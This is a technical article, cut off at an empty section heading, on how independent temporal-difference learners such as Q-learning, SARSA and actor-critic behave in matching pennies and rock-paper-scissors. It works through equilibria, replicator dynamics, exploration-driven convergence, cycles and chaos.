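# Independent temporal-difference learners in matching pennies: cycles, fixed points and chaos

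## The game, the three learning rules and the kinds of long-run behaviour

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Game theorists use it as the simplest example of a game in which a predictable player loses. Researchers in machine learning and statistical physics also use it to study what happens when two programs that learn from reward play each other repeatedly. The programs considered here use temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that compare what an agent expected with what it got and correct the expectation by some fraction of the gap. Neither program accounts for the other's learning. Depending on a few settings, the programs may settle on playing each side with equal probability, cycle around those probabilities, or keep changing their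 play without ever repeating a pattern.

### Why only an even mix is stable

The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, as in the survey by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
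| **Matcher shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every outcome, the loser would have won by showing the other side. From heads–heads, the mismatcher would do better by switching to tails. The matcher would then do better by switching to tails too, after which the mismatcher would switch back to heads, and then so would the matcher. No pair of definite choices (pure strategies) is stable, and the switches always go round the payoff table in the same direction.

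When the players randomise, the matcher shows heads with probability $p$ and the mismatcher shows heads with probability $q$. The matcher earns $q$ on average from heads and $1-q$ from tails, so it prefers heads exactly when $q > 1/2$. The mismatcher earns $1-p$ from heads and $p$ from tails, so it prefers tails exactly when $p > 1/2$. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating alone. If $p$ were above 1/2 in equilibrium, the mismatcher would always show tails, so the matcher would too, making $p = 0$, a contradiction. The same argument rules out $p < 1/2$, so $p = 1/2$. The matcher mixes only if heads and tails earn it the same amount, so $q = 1/2$ as well. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and each player earns an average of 1/2 per round.

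At this equilibrium, every strategy earns 1/2 against the opponent's even mix, so a player who drifts away from the even mix loses nothing until the opponent exploits the drift. Whether two learners reach the even mix and stay there depends on the details of how they learn.

### Three ways to update an estimate

An independent learner updates using only its own actions and rewards, and treats the other player as part of its environment. Bloembergen and colleagues say this approach is attractive because any single-agent algorithm can be used unchanged and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

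Each learner keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. A state is the part of the situation that the agents can observe and that affects rewards; ordinary matching pennies has only one. Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then corrects a single entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

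Here $\delta$ is the TD error, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to future rewards. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, wrote three well-known algorithms in this form. They differ only in what they use as the values of the next and current states.

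| Rule | $V_{\text{next}}$ | $V_{\text{now}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the largest $Q(s',b)$ over all actions $b$ | $Q(s,a)$ |
| SARSA | $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next | $Q(s,a)$ |
| Actor-critic | $V(s')$, from a separate table of state values | $V(s)$, from the same separate table |

SARSA is named after the sequence it uses for one update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The actor-critic learner uses the same TD error to update its table of state values (the critic) and its table of actions (the actor).

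The same experience can raise one learner's estimate and lower another's. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1, a current estimate $Q(s,a) = 0.5$, and a next state in which the two actions have estimates 0.8 and 0.2. Q-learning uses the larger and gets $\delta = 0.1 + 0.72 - 0.5 = 0.32$. If the agent explores and takes the lower-estimate action next, SARSA gets $\delta = 0.1 + 0.18 - 0.5 = -0.22$ and lowers its estimate after a win. If the agent takes the higher-estimate action, SARSA gets the same $\delta$ as Q-learning. An actor-critic learner with $V(s') = 0.77$ and $V(s) = 0.6$ gets $\delta = 0.1 + 0.693 - 0.6 = 0.193$.

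The value a rule subtracts, $V_{\text{now}}$, matters more than the value it uses for the next state. Q-learning and SARSA subtract the entry they are updating, so the entry levels off once it equals the typical target. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the table starts in that range, the entries never leave it. The actor-critic learner subtracts a state value that does not depend on the action taken. Its entries are running preferences more than estimates of reward, and nothing pulls them back, so they have no upper bound.

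Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, use a somewhat different actor-critic learner. The critic keeps a value for each action in each state and computes a state's value by averaging its action values under the agent's current probabilities. The actor then adjusts those probabilities in a separate step, with its own, much smaller learning rate. The paper also omits the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of the reward, which makes every value larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is a factor of ten at $\gamma = 0.9$, so anyone comparing the exploration needed to stabilise play across papers has to convert between the two scales.

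### From estimates to choices

The learners of Barfuss and colleagues turn the table into play with the softmax rule:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

The intensity of choice $\beta$ sets how strongly the estimates affect choices, and its inverse is the temperature, $T = 1/\beta$. With two actions, the rule is easier to understand in terms of the log-ratio, the logarithm of the probability of one action divided by that of the other. The log-ratio equals $\beta$ times the difference between the two estimates, and it is zero when the actions are equally likely. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5 whatever it has learned. If the estimate for heads is 0.2 higher than the estimate for tails, the log-ratio at $\beta = 5$ is 1 and the probability of heads is 0.73, while at $\beta = 50$ the agent almost always chooses heads. The probabilities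 depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Together with the ceiling on Q-learning's entries, this limits how predictable a Q-learner or SARSA learner can become. At $\beta = 5$ the log-ratio cannot exceed 5, so neither action has a probability above 0.993. An actor-critic learner has no such limit and can come as close to always playing one action as its preferences allow.

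The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly old experience loses its influence. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the low setting of Barfuss and colleagues, an old estimate keeps half its weight after about 34 further updates of the same entry. At their high setting, 0.8, it keeps only a fifth after a single update. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent looks, very roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is ten at $\gamma = 0.9$ and barely more than one at $\gamma = 0.1$. In a game with one state, the future is the same whether the agent shows heads or tails, so $\gamma$ cannot favour either. It affects the direction of learning only when actions change the state.

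### Five rounds by hand

Two Q-learners play ordinary matching pennies with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0$. With these values, each update moves the estimate of the chosen action halfway towards the reward just received. At the start, the matcher leans towards tails (estimates 0.4 for heads, 0.6 for tails) and the mismatcher leans towards heads (0.6 and 0.4). In each round below, both players take their more probable action, except in round 3, when the mismatcher is equally likely to take either and plays heads. The last column gives the mismatcher's expected reward from heads, given the matcher's current probabilities.

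| After round | Choices (matcher, mismatcher) | Matcher's estimates, heads / tails | Matcher's probability of heads | Mismatcher's estimates, heads / tails | Mismatcher's probability of heads | True value of heads to the mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | tails, heads | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | heads, heads | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
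| 3 | heads, heads | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 4 | heads, tails | 0.43 / 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 5 | heads, tails | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.20 / 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

At the start the matcher mostly shows tails, so the mismatcher's best reply is heads. The mismatcher wins round 1 with heads and becomes more likely to show heads again. The matcher, having lost with tails, raises its probability of heads to 0.62, so the mismatcher's best reply is now tails. The mismatcher switches to tails only after two defeats. This makes tails the matcher's best reply, but by then the matcher shows heads with probability 0.94. After round 5 the matcher is back to favouring tails and the mismatcher is almost certain to show tails, so the mismatcher's best reply is heads again. The pair has gone a good part of the way round the payoff table, in the direction of the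 players' incentives.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992, as Bloembergen and colleagues recount, that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a single agent if the agent updates every action in every state often enough and lowers its learning rate towards zero. The proof assumes a Markov decision process, in which one agent makes the decisions and the chances of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action and stay the same over time. The proof needs this assumption because it relies on a fixed table of true values towards which the updates pull the estimates on average. The run above has no such table. The true value of heads to the mismatcher went from 0.73 to 0.06 and up to 0.61 within five rounds, and the estimate lagged behind, too high as the value fell and too low as it rose. Bloembergen and colleagues call this pursuing a moving target. Lowering the learning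 rate does not make the proof apply, because a smaller $\alpha$ slows the changes in both the true values and the estimates.

The trouble arises because the opponent changes its strategy. Randomness alone would do no harm. If the matcher had kept its starting probabilities for ever, heads would always have been worth 0.73 to the mismatcher and tails 0.27. The mismatcher's estimates would have settled near those values, with small fluctuations, and it would have shown heads in about 91 per cent of rounds. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) makes the same exception, noting that single-agent algorithms suffice against opponents that randomise but do not learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore classes the independent learner's view of the world as an analogy. It holds exactly while the other agents do not change, and breaks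 down when all the agents change at once during training.

Independent learners can converge even when there is no proof that they will. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they may fail to converge outside several special settings, yet they often perform well enough in practice. One therefore has to work out their long-run behaviour for each game and choice of settings.

### Fixed points, orbits and chaos

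A run like the one above depends on chance, and another sequence of coin faces would have given another table. Analysts therefore often study the deterministic limit, in which averages replace sampled rewards and transitions. Barfuss and colleagues obtain it by letting the agents play a batch of $K$ rounds with their probabilities held fixed, averaging the TD errors over the batch, updating once, and then letting $K$ go to infinity. This gives a rule that maps the current probabilities to the next ones without randomness. A single point, $(p,q)$ in ordinary matching pennies, then represents the pair of learners, and learning moves that point along a trajectory. Other authors also make the steps infinitely small, which gives differential equations.

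A fixed point is a position that the learning rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if trajectories that start near it converge to it, and unstable if at least some of them leave. For Q-learners with a constant $\beta$ in the one-state game, a fixed point is a quantal response equilibrium, a pair of mixed strategies in which each player's softmax choice is consistent with the other's. Matching pennies has only one. Under softmax the matcher shows heads more than half the time exactly when $q > 1/2$, and the mismatcher does so exactly when $p < 1/2$. Both conditions hold only if $p = q = 1/2$. Exploration therefore leaves the fixed point at the Nash equilibrium, whereas in many other games it shifts it away. The remaining question is whether the learners reach it.

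Trajectories can also form two kinds of closed path, which look alike on a plot. Trajectories near a neutral orbit neither approach it nor move away, just as a frictionless pendulum that is given a push swings a little wider from then on. A limit cycle is an isolated closed path that nearby trajectories approach, just as the pendulum of a clock returns to its usual swing after a push. The difference matters because a small change to the model, such as a finite learning rate or a little exploration, generally destroys neutral orbits but leaves a limit cycle in place. If the learners move in finite steps, a periodic orbit may consist of only a few points visited in rotation.

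Quasi-periodic motion combines two or more oscillations whose periods have no common multiple. The trajectory never repeats, but it stays on a smooth surface and remains predictable for a very long time. Chaotic motion also never repeats, and two trajectories move apart until they are unrelated, however close together they start.

The largest Lyapunov exponent measures that growth. If $d(0)$ is a tiny initial distance between two trajectories and $d(t)$ the distance after $t$ steps, it is the long-run value of

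$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{d(t)}{d(0)}$$

as $d(0)$ shrinks to zero. At $\lambda = 0.01$ a gap of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range of probabilities in about 1,400 steps. The exponent is negative for a stable fixed point and for a stable rotation among a few points. It is zero for neutral orbits and quasi-periodic motion, where gaps grow at most in proportion to time, and also for a limit cycle in continuous time, because a head start along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. A positive value on a bounded trajectory is the usual sign of chaos. It is a sign and not a proof: trajectories also separate exponentially next to an unstable fixed point, so if learners have run into a corner where one of them always loses, a computer can report a positive exponent for a pair that has all but stopped moving. The trajectory itself has to keep wandering.

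### The game with two states

With one state and two actions, the deterministic limit in continuous time is a flow in a plane, where trajectories cannot be chaotic because they cannot cross. In two-state matching pennies, each agent has a probability of playing the first action in each state, so four numbers describe the pair's strategies and this argument no longer rules out chaos.

Barfuss and colleagues took the game from earlier work and explain it with penalty kicks. In state 1, agent 1 is the goalkeeper and wins if both agents choose the same side. In state 2, the agents swap roles, and agent 1 wins if they choose different sides. Agent 1's payoff is again listed first.

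| Agent 1's action, agent 2's action | Payoffs in state 1 | Payoffs in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Agent 1 alone decides whether the state changes. In the 2019 version, by Barfuss and colleagues, the game moves from state 1 to state 2 when agent 1 takes action 1, and back when agent 1 takes action 2. Otherwise the state stays the same, so it shows agent 1's last action. The 2026 version, by Geng and colleagues, has the same payoffs but calls the states A and B and the actions heads and tails. There the state switches whenever agent 1 plays heads, so it depends on whether agent 1 has played heads an even or an odd number of times.

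The 2019 and 2026 transition rules define the same game, with the two action labels swapped in the second state. Swapping these labels for both agents turns the 2019 rule into the 2026 one and leaves the payoffs unchanged, because they depend only on whether the choices agree. The learners keep separate entries for each state, and their updates do not depend on the labels, so their behaviour is the same in both versions except that each action probability p in the second state becomes 1 − p. For example, Geng and colleagues use a starting point in which agent 1 plays heads with probability 0.92 in state B, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08 for action 1 in state 2 of the older version. Any difference in behaviour between the two papers must therefore come from the learning rules, the parameters or the starting points.

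Playing each action with probability 0.5 in both states is an equilibrium here too, and gives each agent an average reward of 0.5 per round. Against an opponent who plays this way, both states are worth the same and an agent cannot change its average reward. Agent 2's action never influences the next state, so the future value is the same for both of its actions. In the deterministic limit, only immediate rewards therefore affect how its strategy changes, however large its discount factor. Away from the equilibrium, Agent 1 has to weigh its immediate reward against the value of the next state.

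Suppose, in the 2019 version, that agent 2 takes action 1 nine times out of ten in state 1 and mixes evenly in state 2, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Agent 1 does best to take action 1 in state 1, where it then wins 90 per cent of the time, and to return there as soon as it can. With rewards weighted by $1-\gamma$, state 1 is worth 0.711 to it and state 2 is worth 0.689. In state 2 either action wins half the time, but action 2 is worth 0.689 and action 1 only 0.671, because action 2 leads back to state 1. Agent 1 therefore starts to favour action 2 in state 2, and agent 2, who is the matcher there, can gain by favouring it too. The bias in state 1 has thus produced a bias in state 2. At $\gamma = 0$ the states no longer affect each other in this way, and the game becomes two separate games of matching pennies.

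## Continuous-time equations for the one-state game

In ordinary matching pennies, each learner keeps only two estimates, one for heads and one for tails. When the learning steps are small, a pair of differential equations describes the average course of play, and one can work out nearly everything about them by hand. *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) and *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2003) both derive these equations, which have the form biologists use for competition between types in a population, with one extra term.

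### From Q-learning to the replicator equation

Set $\gamma = 0$, so that an update moves the estimate $Q_i$ of action $i$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward. As in the deterministic limit, the learner plays a large batch of rounds between updates, and the average reward $r_i$ of each action replaces the sampled one. Divide time into short intervals of length $\delta t$ and let each update close a fraction $\alpha\,\delta t$ of the gap. As $\delta t$ shrinks to zero, the estimates follow

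$$\dot Q_i = \alpha\,(r_i - Q_i)$$

where the dot stands for the rate of change. The learner chooses action $i$ with the softmax probability $x_i = e^{\beta Q_i}/\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}$. Differentiating this gives

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \beta\Big(\dot Q_i - \sum_k x_k \dot Q_k\Big)$$

so an action becomes more likely when its estimate rises faster than the average estimate. Inserting $\dot Q_i$ leaves the estimates themselves on the right-hand side. To remove them, take the logarithm of the softmax rule, which gives $\beta Q_i = \ln x_i + C$. The constant $C$ is the same for every action, so it cancels when one subtracts the average. What remains is

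$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \alpha\beta\Big(r_i - \sum_k x_k r_k\Big) - \alpha\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_k x_k \ln x_k\Big)$$

The part multiplied by $\alpha\beta$ is the replicator equation. In biology, $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in a population, which grows if the type reproduces faster than average. Here $x_i$ is a probability, and reward takes the place of reproduction. The part multiplied by $\alpha$ alone is the exploration term, which is zero when all actions are equally likely and otherwise makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely. Bloembergen and colleagues compare the two parts to selection and mutation.

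The balance between the two terms depends only on $\beta$. The learning rate multiplies both, so it changes how fast the learners move along their path but not the path itself. This holds only for infinitely small steps, because finite steps can overshoot.

Sato and Crutchfield started from a slightly different rule, in which the learner adds the whole reward to its estimate and forgets a fixed fraction of the old estimate. Their version makes it clear that the exploration term comes from forgetting. Rewards push the estimates apart, and forgetting lets them drift back together. A learner that forgets nothing obeys the replicator equation without the exploration term. So does the actor-critic learner of Barfuss and colleagues, whose preferences do not fade either, if one averages its updates in the same way.

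The derivation assumes that the learner updates its estimates for all actions at every step. Bloembergen and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning updates only the action just taken, so its behaviour departs from the equation. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, mention two ways to make the assumption hold. The learner can use the batch of rounds described above, or it can divide each update by the probability of the chosen action. With the second method, an action with probability 0.05 is updated on average once every twenty rounds, but each update is twenty times as large.

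### Matching pennies in log-ratios

Let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads, and let

$$u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad v = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

be their log-ratios. Heads has an advantage in average reward of $2q-1$ for the matcher and $1-2p$ for the mismatcher, so the equations become

$$\dot u = \alpha\big[\beta(2q-1) - u\big], \qquad \dot v = \alpha\big[\beta(1-2p) - v\big]$$

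Each log-ratio moves in the direction of the current advantage, while the exploration term pulls it back toward zero. A positive discount factor $\gamma$ does not change these equations unless the rule multiplies the reward by $1-\gamma$, in which case $\beta(1-\gamma)$ replaces $\beta$ throughout.

### Without exploration, play circles for ever

Drop the exploration term, as for a learner with perfect memory. Now follow the quantity $p(1-p)q(1-q)$, which is 1/16 when both players mix evenly and falls to zero when either becomes fully predictable. Because $\dot p = p(1-p)\dot u$, and likewise for $q$,

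$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\big[p(1-p)q(1-q)\big] = (1-2p)\,\dot u + (1-2q)\,\dot v = \alpha\beta\,(1-2p)\big[(2q-1) + (1-2q)\big] = 0$$

The quantity never changes, so the pair must stay for ever on the curve where it started. These curves are closed loops around the even mix, one inside another, and each is a neutral orbit. The same conservation holds in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability. Sato and Crutchfield give the general formula, which for matching pennies reduces to $-\tfrac12\ln[p(1-p)q(1-q)]$. It plays the role that energy plays for a frictionless pendulum, and physicists call such a system Hamiltonian. (With payoffs of 1 and 0 the players' winnings add up to 1 and not 0, but only differences between payoffs enter the equations.)

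For the pair that played five rounds by hand earlier, starting at $p = 0.27$ and $q = 0.73$, the conserved quantity $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ is about 0.039, so each player's probability of heads would swing between 0.19 and 0.81 forever.

The players' strategies nevertheless average to the equilibrium over each lap. Because $u$ returns to its starting value, its rate of change, which is proportional to $2q-1$, averages zero, so $q$ averages exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applied to $v$ shows that $p$ also averages 1/2. The matcher wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and the product $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ is proportional to the rate of change of $\ln[p(1-p)]$, which also averages zero over a lap. The matcher's chance of winning therefore averages one half, though in the example it moves between 0.39 and 0.61 during a lap. Someone who looked only at long-run frequencies would mistake this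 cycling for convergence to the equilibrium.

The averaging argument works because the log-ratios stay bounded, and in some larger games they do not. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, discuss a game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, with three actions per player. Trajectories of the replicator equation in this game spiral outwards from the equilibrium to a cycle of six outcomes. The shortest possible cycles have four outcomes, like the one in matching pennies. Under fictitious play, where each player replies to the other's past frequencies, the time average along a stable four-outcome cycle converges to the Nash equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou credit Krishna and Sjöström with the proof that longer cycles do not have this property in two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium.

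### With exploration, play spirals inwards

As a patch of starting points in the plane of $u$ and $v$ moves with the flow, its area grows at a relative rate of $\partial\dot u/\partial u + \partial\dot v/\partial v$. Without exploration both derivatives are zero, so the patch changes shape but keeps its area. Restoring the exploration term makes each derivative equal to $-\alpha$, so the area of every patch shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\alpha t}$. Kianercy and Galstyan base their convergence proof on this contraction.

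The flow has no closed orbits because it shrinks every area. No trajectory could cross a closed orbit, so the flow would carry the region inside it onto itself and leave its area unchanged. Trajectories also stay bounded, because once a log-ratio exceeds $\beta$ in absolute value, the pull towards zero is stronger than any possible advantage in reward, and the log-ratio shrinks in size.

For a smooth flow in a plane, this means the trajectory must approach a rest point. The equations assign one direction of motion to each point, so trajectories cannot cross. Suppose a trajectory goes round and cuts the same short line twice. The loop it has made, together with the piece of the line between the two cuts, forms a boundary that the later motion cannot get back across. Each later cut must therefore fall further along the line in the same direction. In a bounded region these cuts converge to a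 limit, and the trajectory approaches a closed orbit or rest points. This is the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. It also rules out chaos in smooth two-dimensional flows, because chaos needs a trajectory to return sometimes further in and sometimes further out.

The only rest point in matching pennies is the quantal response equilibrium, where both players mix evenly. A coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice, can have three rest points when there is little exploration. In matching pennies, with any exploration above zero, every pair of learners that starts with some chance of each action converges to the even mix.

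The quantity $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ leads to the same conclusion more directly. With exploration the reward terms still cancel, and the rest add up to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\big[p(1-p)q(1-q)\big] = \alpha\big[(2p-1)\,u + (2q-1)\,v\big]$$

Since $2p-1$ and $u$ always have the same sign, the right-hand side is positive everywhere except at the even mix. The quantity therefore rises to its maximum, and the pair crosses from loop to loop towards the centre. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved a far more general version. They measured distance from the rest point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For matching pennies it equals the conserved quantity of the previous section up to a constant. They showed that this distance falls exponentially if all the players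 explore, in any network whose players' payoffs sum to zero, possibly after rescaling each player's payoffs, and with any number of players and actions.

Close to the rest point one can calculate the shape of the spiral. There $2q-1 \approx v/2$ and $2p-1 \approx u/2$, so with time measured in units of $1/\alpha$ the equations become

$$\dot u = -u + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,v, \qquad \dot v = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,u - v$$

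The eigenvalues of this system are $-1 \pm i\beta/2$. The real part makes the distance to the rest point shrink like $e^{-t}$ for every $\beta$, and the imaginary part makes the pair circle that point with period $4\pi/\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ a turn takes about 2.5 time units and shrinks the distance to 8 per cent of its starting value. From log-ratios of $-1$ and $1$, one turn brings both players' probabilities to within about 0.02 of one half.

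A higher $\beta$ makes the learners circle the fixed point faster but not approach it faster. At $\beta = 50$, each turn leaves them at 78 per cent of their previous distance from it, so they need about nine turns to get ten times closer, compared with about one at $\beta = 5$. On a plot, this looks much like a closed orbit. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that an earlier study mistook such slow convergence for limit cycles.

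One time unit is $1/\alpha$ updates, so at $\beta = 5$ a full turn lasts about 126 updates when $\alpha = 0.02$. At $\alpha = 0.8$ it would last only about three, too few for a smooth curve to describe it well.

### When only one player explores

Suppose the matcher has perfect memory while the mismatcher explores, and both respond to rewards at the same speed $\alpha\beta$. Then $\ln[p(1-p)q(1-q)]$ changes at rate $\alpha(2q-1)v$, which is positive unless the mismatcher is mixing evenly. Any bias in the matcher's play immediately moves the mismatcher away from $q = 1/2$, so the quantity keeps increasing and both players converge to the even mix. They converge more slowly than when both explore. The eigenvalues are now $-\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac12\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ in the same time units, so at $\beta = 5$ the distance to the even mix shrinks half as fast, while a turn around it takes almost the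 same time.

Leonardos and colleagues studied this case for all two-player, two-action games whose only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing. Their convergence theorem requires every player to explore, so for a lone explorer they calculated the rest points and ran simulations. In an asymmetric version of matching pennies, the simulated players' strategies cycled when neither explored and converged when one did. The same happened in rock-paper-scissors, although at low exploration rates the trajectories were still spiralling inwards after twenty million small steps.

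Where the players end up depends on the explorer's temperature. Up to a critical temperature, the explorer plays exactly its own Nash mix, while the mix of the player who does not explore moves away from equilibrium. Above that temperature, the player who does not explore settles on a single action. The exception is ordinary matching pennies, where the rest point is the even mix at every temperature.

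The result does not extend to larger groups. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a chain of seven players, each trying to match the next and to differ from the previous one, and let only three of them explore. Some players further down the chain ended up with different strategies in different runs.

### What exploration costs in an unequal game

Exploration does not move the fixed point in matching pennies, because softmax pulls towards the even mix, which is also the equilibrium. To see its effect when the equilibrium is elsewhere, suppose that player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and wins nothing otherwise. Player 1 gets $2q$ on average from heads and $1-q$ from tails, so it is indifferent at $q = 1/3$. Player 2 loses $2p$ on average with heads and $1-p$ with tails, so it is indifferent at $p = 1/3$. The Nash equilibrium is therefore $(1/3, 1/3)$.

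With exploration, the rest point is the quantal response equilibrium, where the log-ratios match the differences in reward:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(3q-1), \qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta\,(1-3p)$$

The first condition makes $p$ rise with $q$, and the second makes $q$ fall as $p$ rises. The two curves can therefore meet only once, so there is one solution for each $\beta$. Every interior start converges to it. The numerical solutions are below, and the last column shows the most that either player could gain per round by switching to its best reply.

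| Intensity of choice $\beta$ | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Largest gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.338 | 0.329 | 0.005 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

At $\beta = 5$ player 1 shows heads more often than at the Nash equilibrium, as expected, because exploration pulls its probability of heads towards one half. Player 2's probability of heads is further from one half than at the equilibrium, because player 1's extra heads lower player 2's payoff from showing heads, and this outweighs the effect of player 2's own exploration.

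Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, found an exact formula for the last column. At a quantal response equilibrium, the most a player with temperature $T$ could gain by deviating alone is

$$T\Big(\max_i \ln x_i - \sum_i x_i \ln x_i\Big)$$

At $\beta = 5$, where $T = 0.2$, this gives 0.035 for player 1 and 0.050 for player 2. For an even mix the bracket is zero, which matches the result for ordinary matching pennies. Lowering the temperature reduces the loss, but the players then circle the rest point more times before they settle.

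If only player 2 explores, player 2's probability of heads at the rest point is exactly 1/3, because player 1 keeps adjusting until it is indifferent between heads and tails. Player 1's probability of heads becomes $(1 + T\ln 2)/3$, which is 0.38 at $T = 0.2$. The excess over 1/3 offsets the pull of exploration on player 2 towards the even mix. At $T = 2/\ln 2$, about 2.9, player 1 always shows heads. As exploration increases further, player 1 continues to do so and player 2's probability of heads moves towards 1/2.

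### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

The argument against chaos relies on smooth motion and on a state that two numbers describe completely. Kianercy and Galstyan give an example where the motion is not smooth. Learners that choose the action they estimate to be best, except for a fixed share of random choices, switch abruptly between actions. An earlier study found that from some starting points such learners never settle, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

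Adding a third action gives the system enough dimensions for chaos. In rock-paper-scissors each player has two free probabilities, since the third follows from the other two, so the pair moves in four dimensions. Four is the smallest number of dimensions in which a Hamiltonian system can be chaotic. Because energy is conserved, each trajectory stays on a three-dimensional surface, whereas in matching pennies it stays on a curve. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied the replicator equations for rock-paper-scissors without exploration. The payoffs were 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, and a tie gave $\epsilon$ to one player and $-\epsilon$ to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum.

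They followed trajectories from a series of starting points and calculated Lyapunov exponents for five of them, in which one player began with a probability of paper between 0.01 and 0.05. At $\epsilon = 0$ the motion was quasi-periodic, so the true exponents are zero. The computed ones were 0.0014 or less, which indicates the size of the numerical error. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the three starts with the lowest probability of paper had largest exponents of 0.049, 0.035 and 0.017, while those of the other two were indistinguishable from zero. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ four of the five were chaotic, and the largest exponent was 0.062. With an exponent of 0.049, a gap of one millionth grows to the full range of probabilities in about 280 time units of length $1/(\alpha\beta)$. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that one cannot predict which kind of motion a given start will produce.

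The average payoff along all these trajectories still equals the payoff at the Nash equilibrium, but the payoff in a single round can be far from it. Sato and colleagues argue that chaos also makes such play sustainable. If an opponent's strategy cycles regularly, as in matching pennies without exploration, a player who can extrapolate the cycle will win more than half the time, but this doesn't work against a chaotic opponent. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the Nash equilibrium or become chaotic.

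Exploration removes the chaos from the zero-sum game. The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues covers rock-paper-scissors, so if both players explore at all, play converges from every interior start to one third on each action. Volume contraction alone would not prove this, because in four dimensions a shrinking volume can still collapse onto a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor. Sato and Crutchfield found both when they let the players' memories fade at a rate of 0.01 and made the game non-zero-sum. Play approached a limit cycle when ties were worth 0.5 to one player and 0.025 to the other, and it was chaotic when they were worth 0.5 and $-0.365$.

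The amount of exploration needed for convergence in such a game depends on how far the game is from zero-sum. Hussain and colleagues proved that two Q-learners converge to a unique rest point if both temperatures exceed half the norm (a measure of size) of the matrix whose entries are the sum of the two players' payoffs in each outcome. In rock-paper-scissors the payoffs cancel except in ties, so the threshold is half the sum of the two tie payoffs. It is about 0.07 for Sato and Crutchfield's chaotic example and about 0.26 for their limit cycle.

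## Finite learning rates and overshooting

The differential equations describe learners whose updates are infinitely small. A learner with a learning rate of 0.02 or 0.8 moves in steps and keeps its probabilities fixed during each one. By the end of a step the opponent has moved too, so the learner has responded to an advantage that has partly disappeared. In matching pennies this delay always pushes the pair away from the even mix. Exploration pulls it back, and the learning rate determines which effect is stronger.

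### The threshold for a stable even mix

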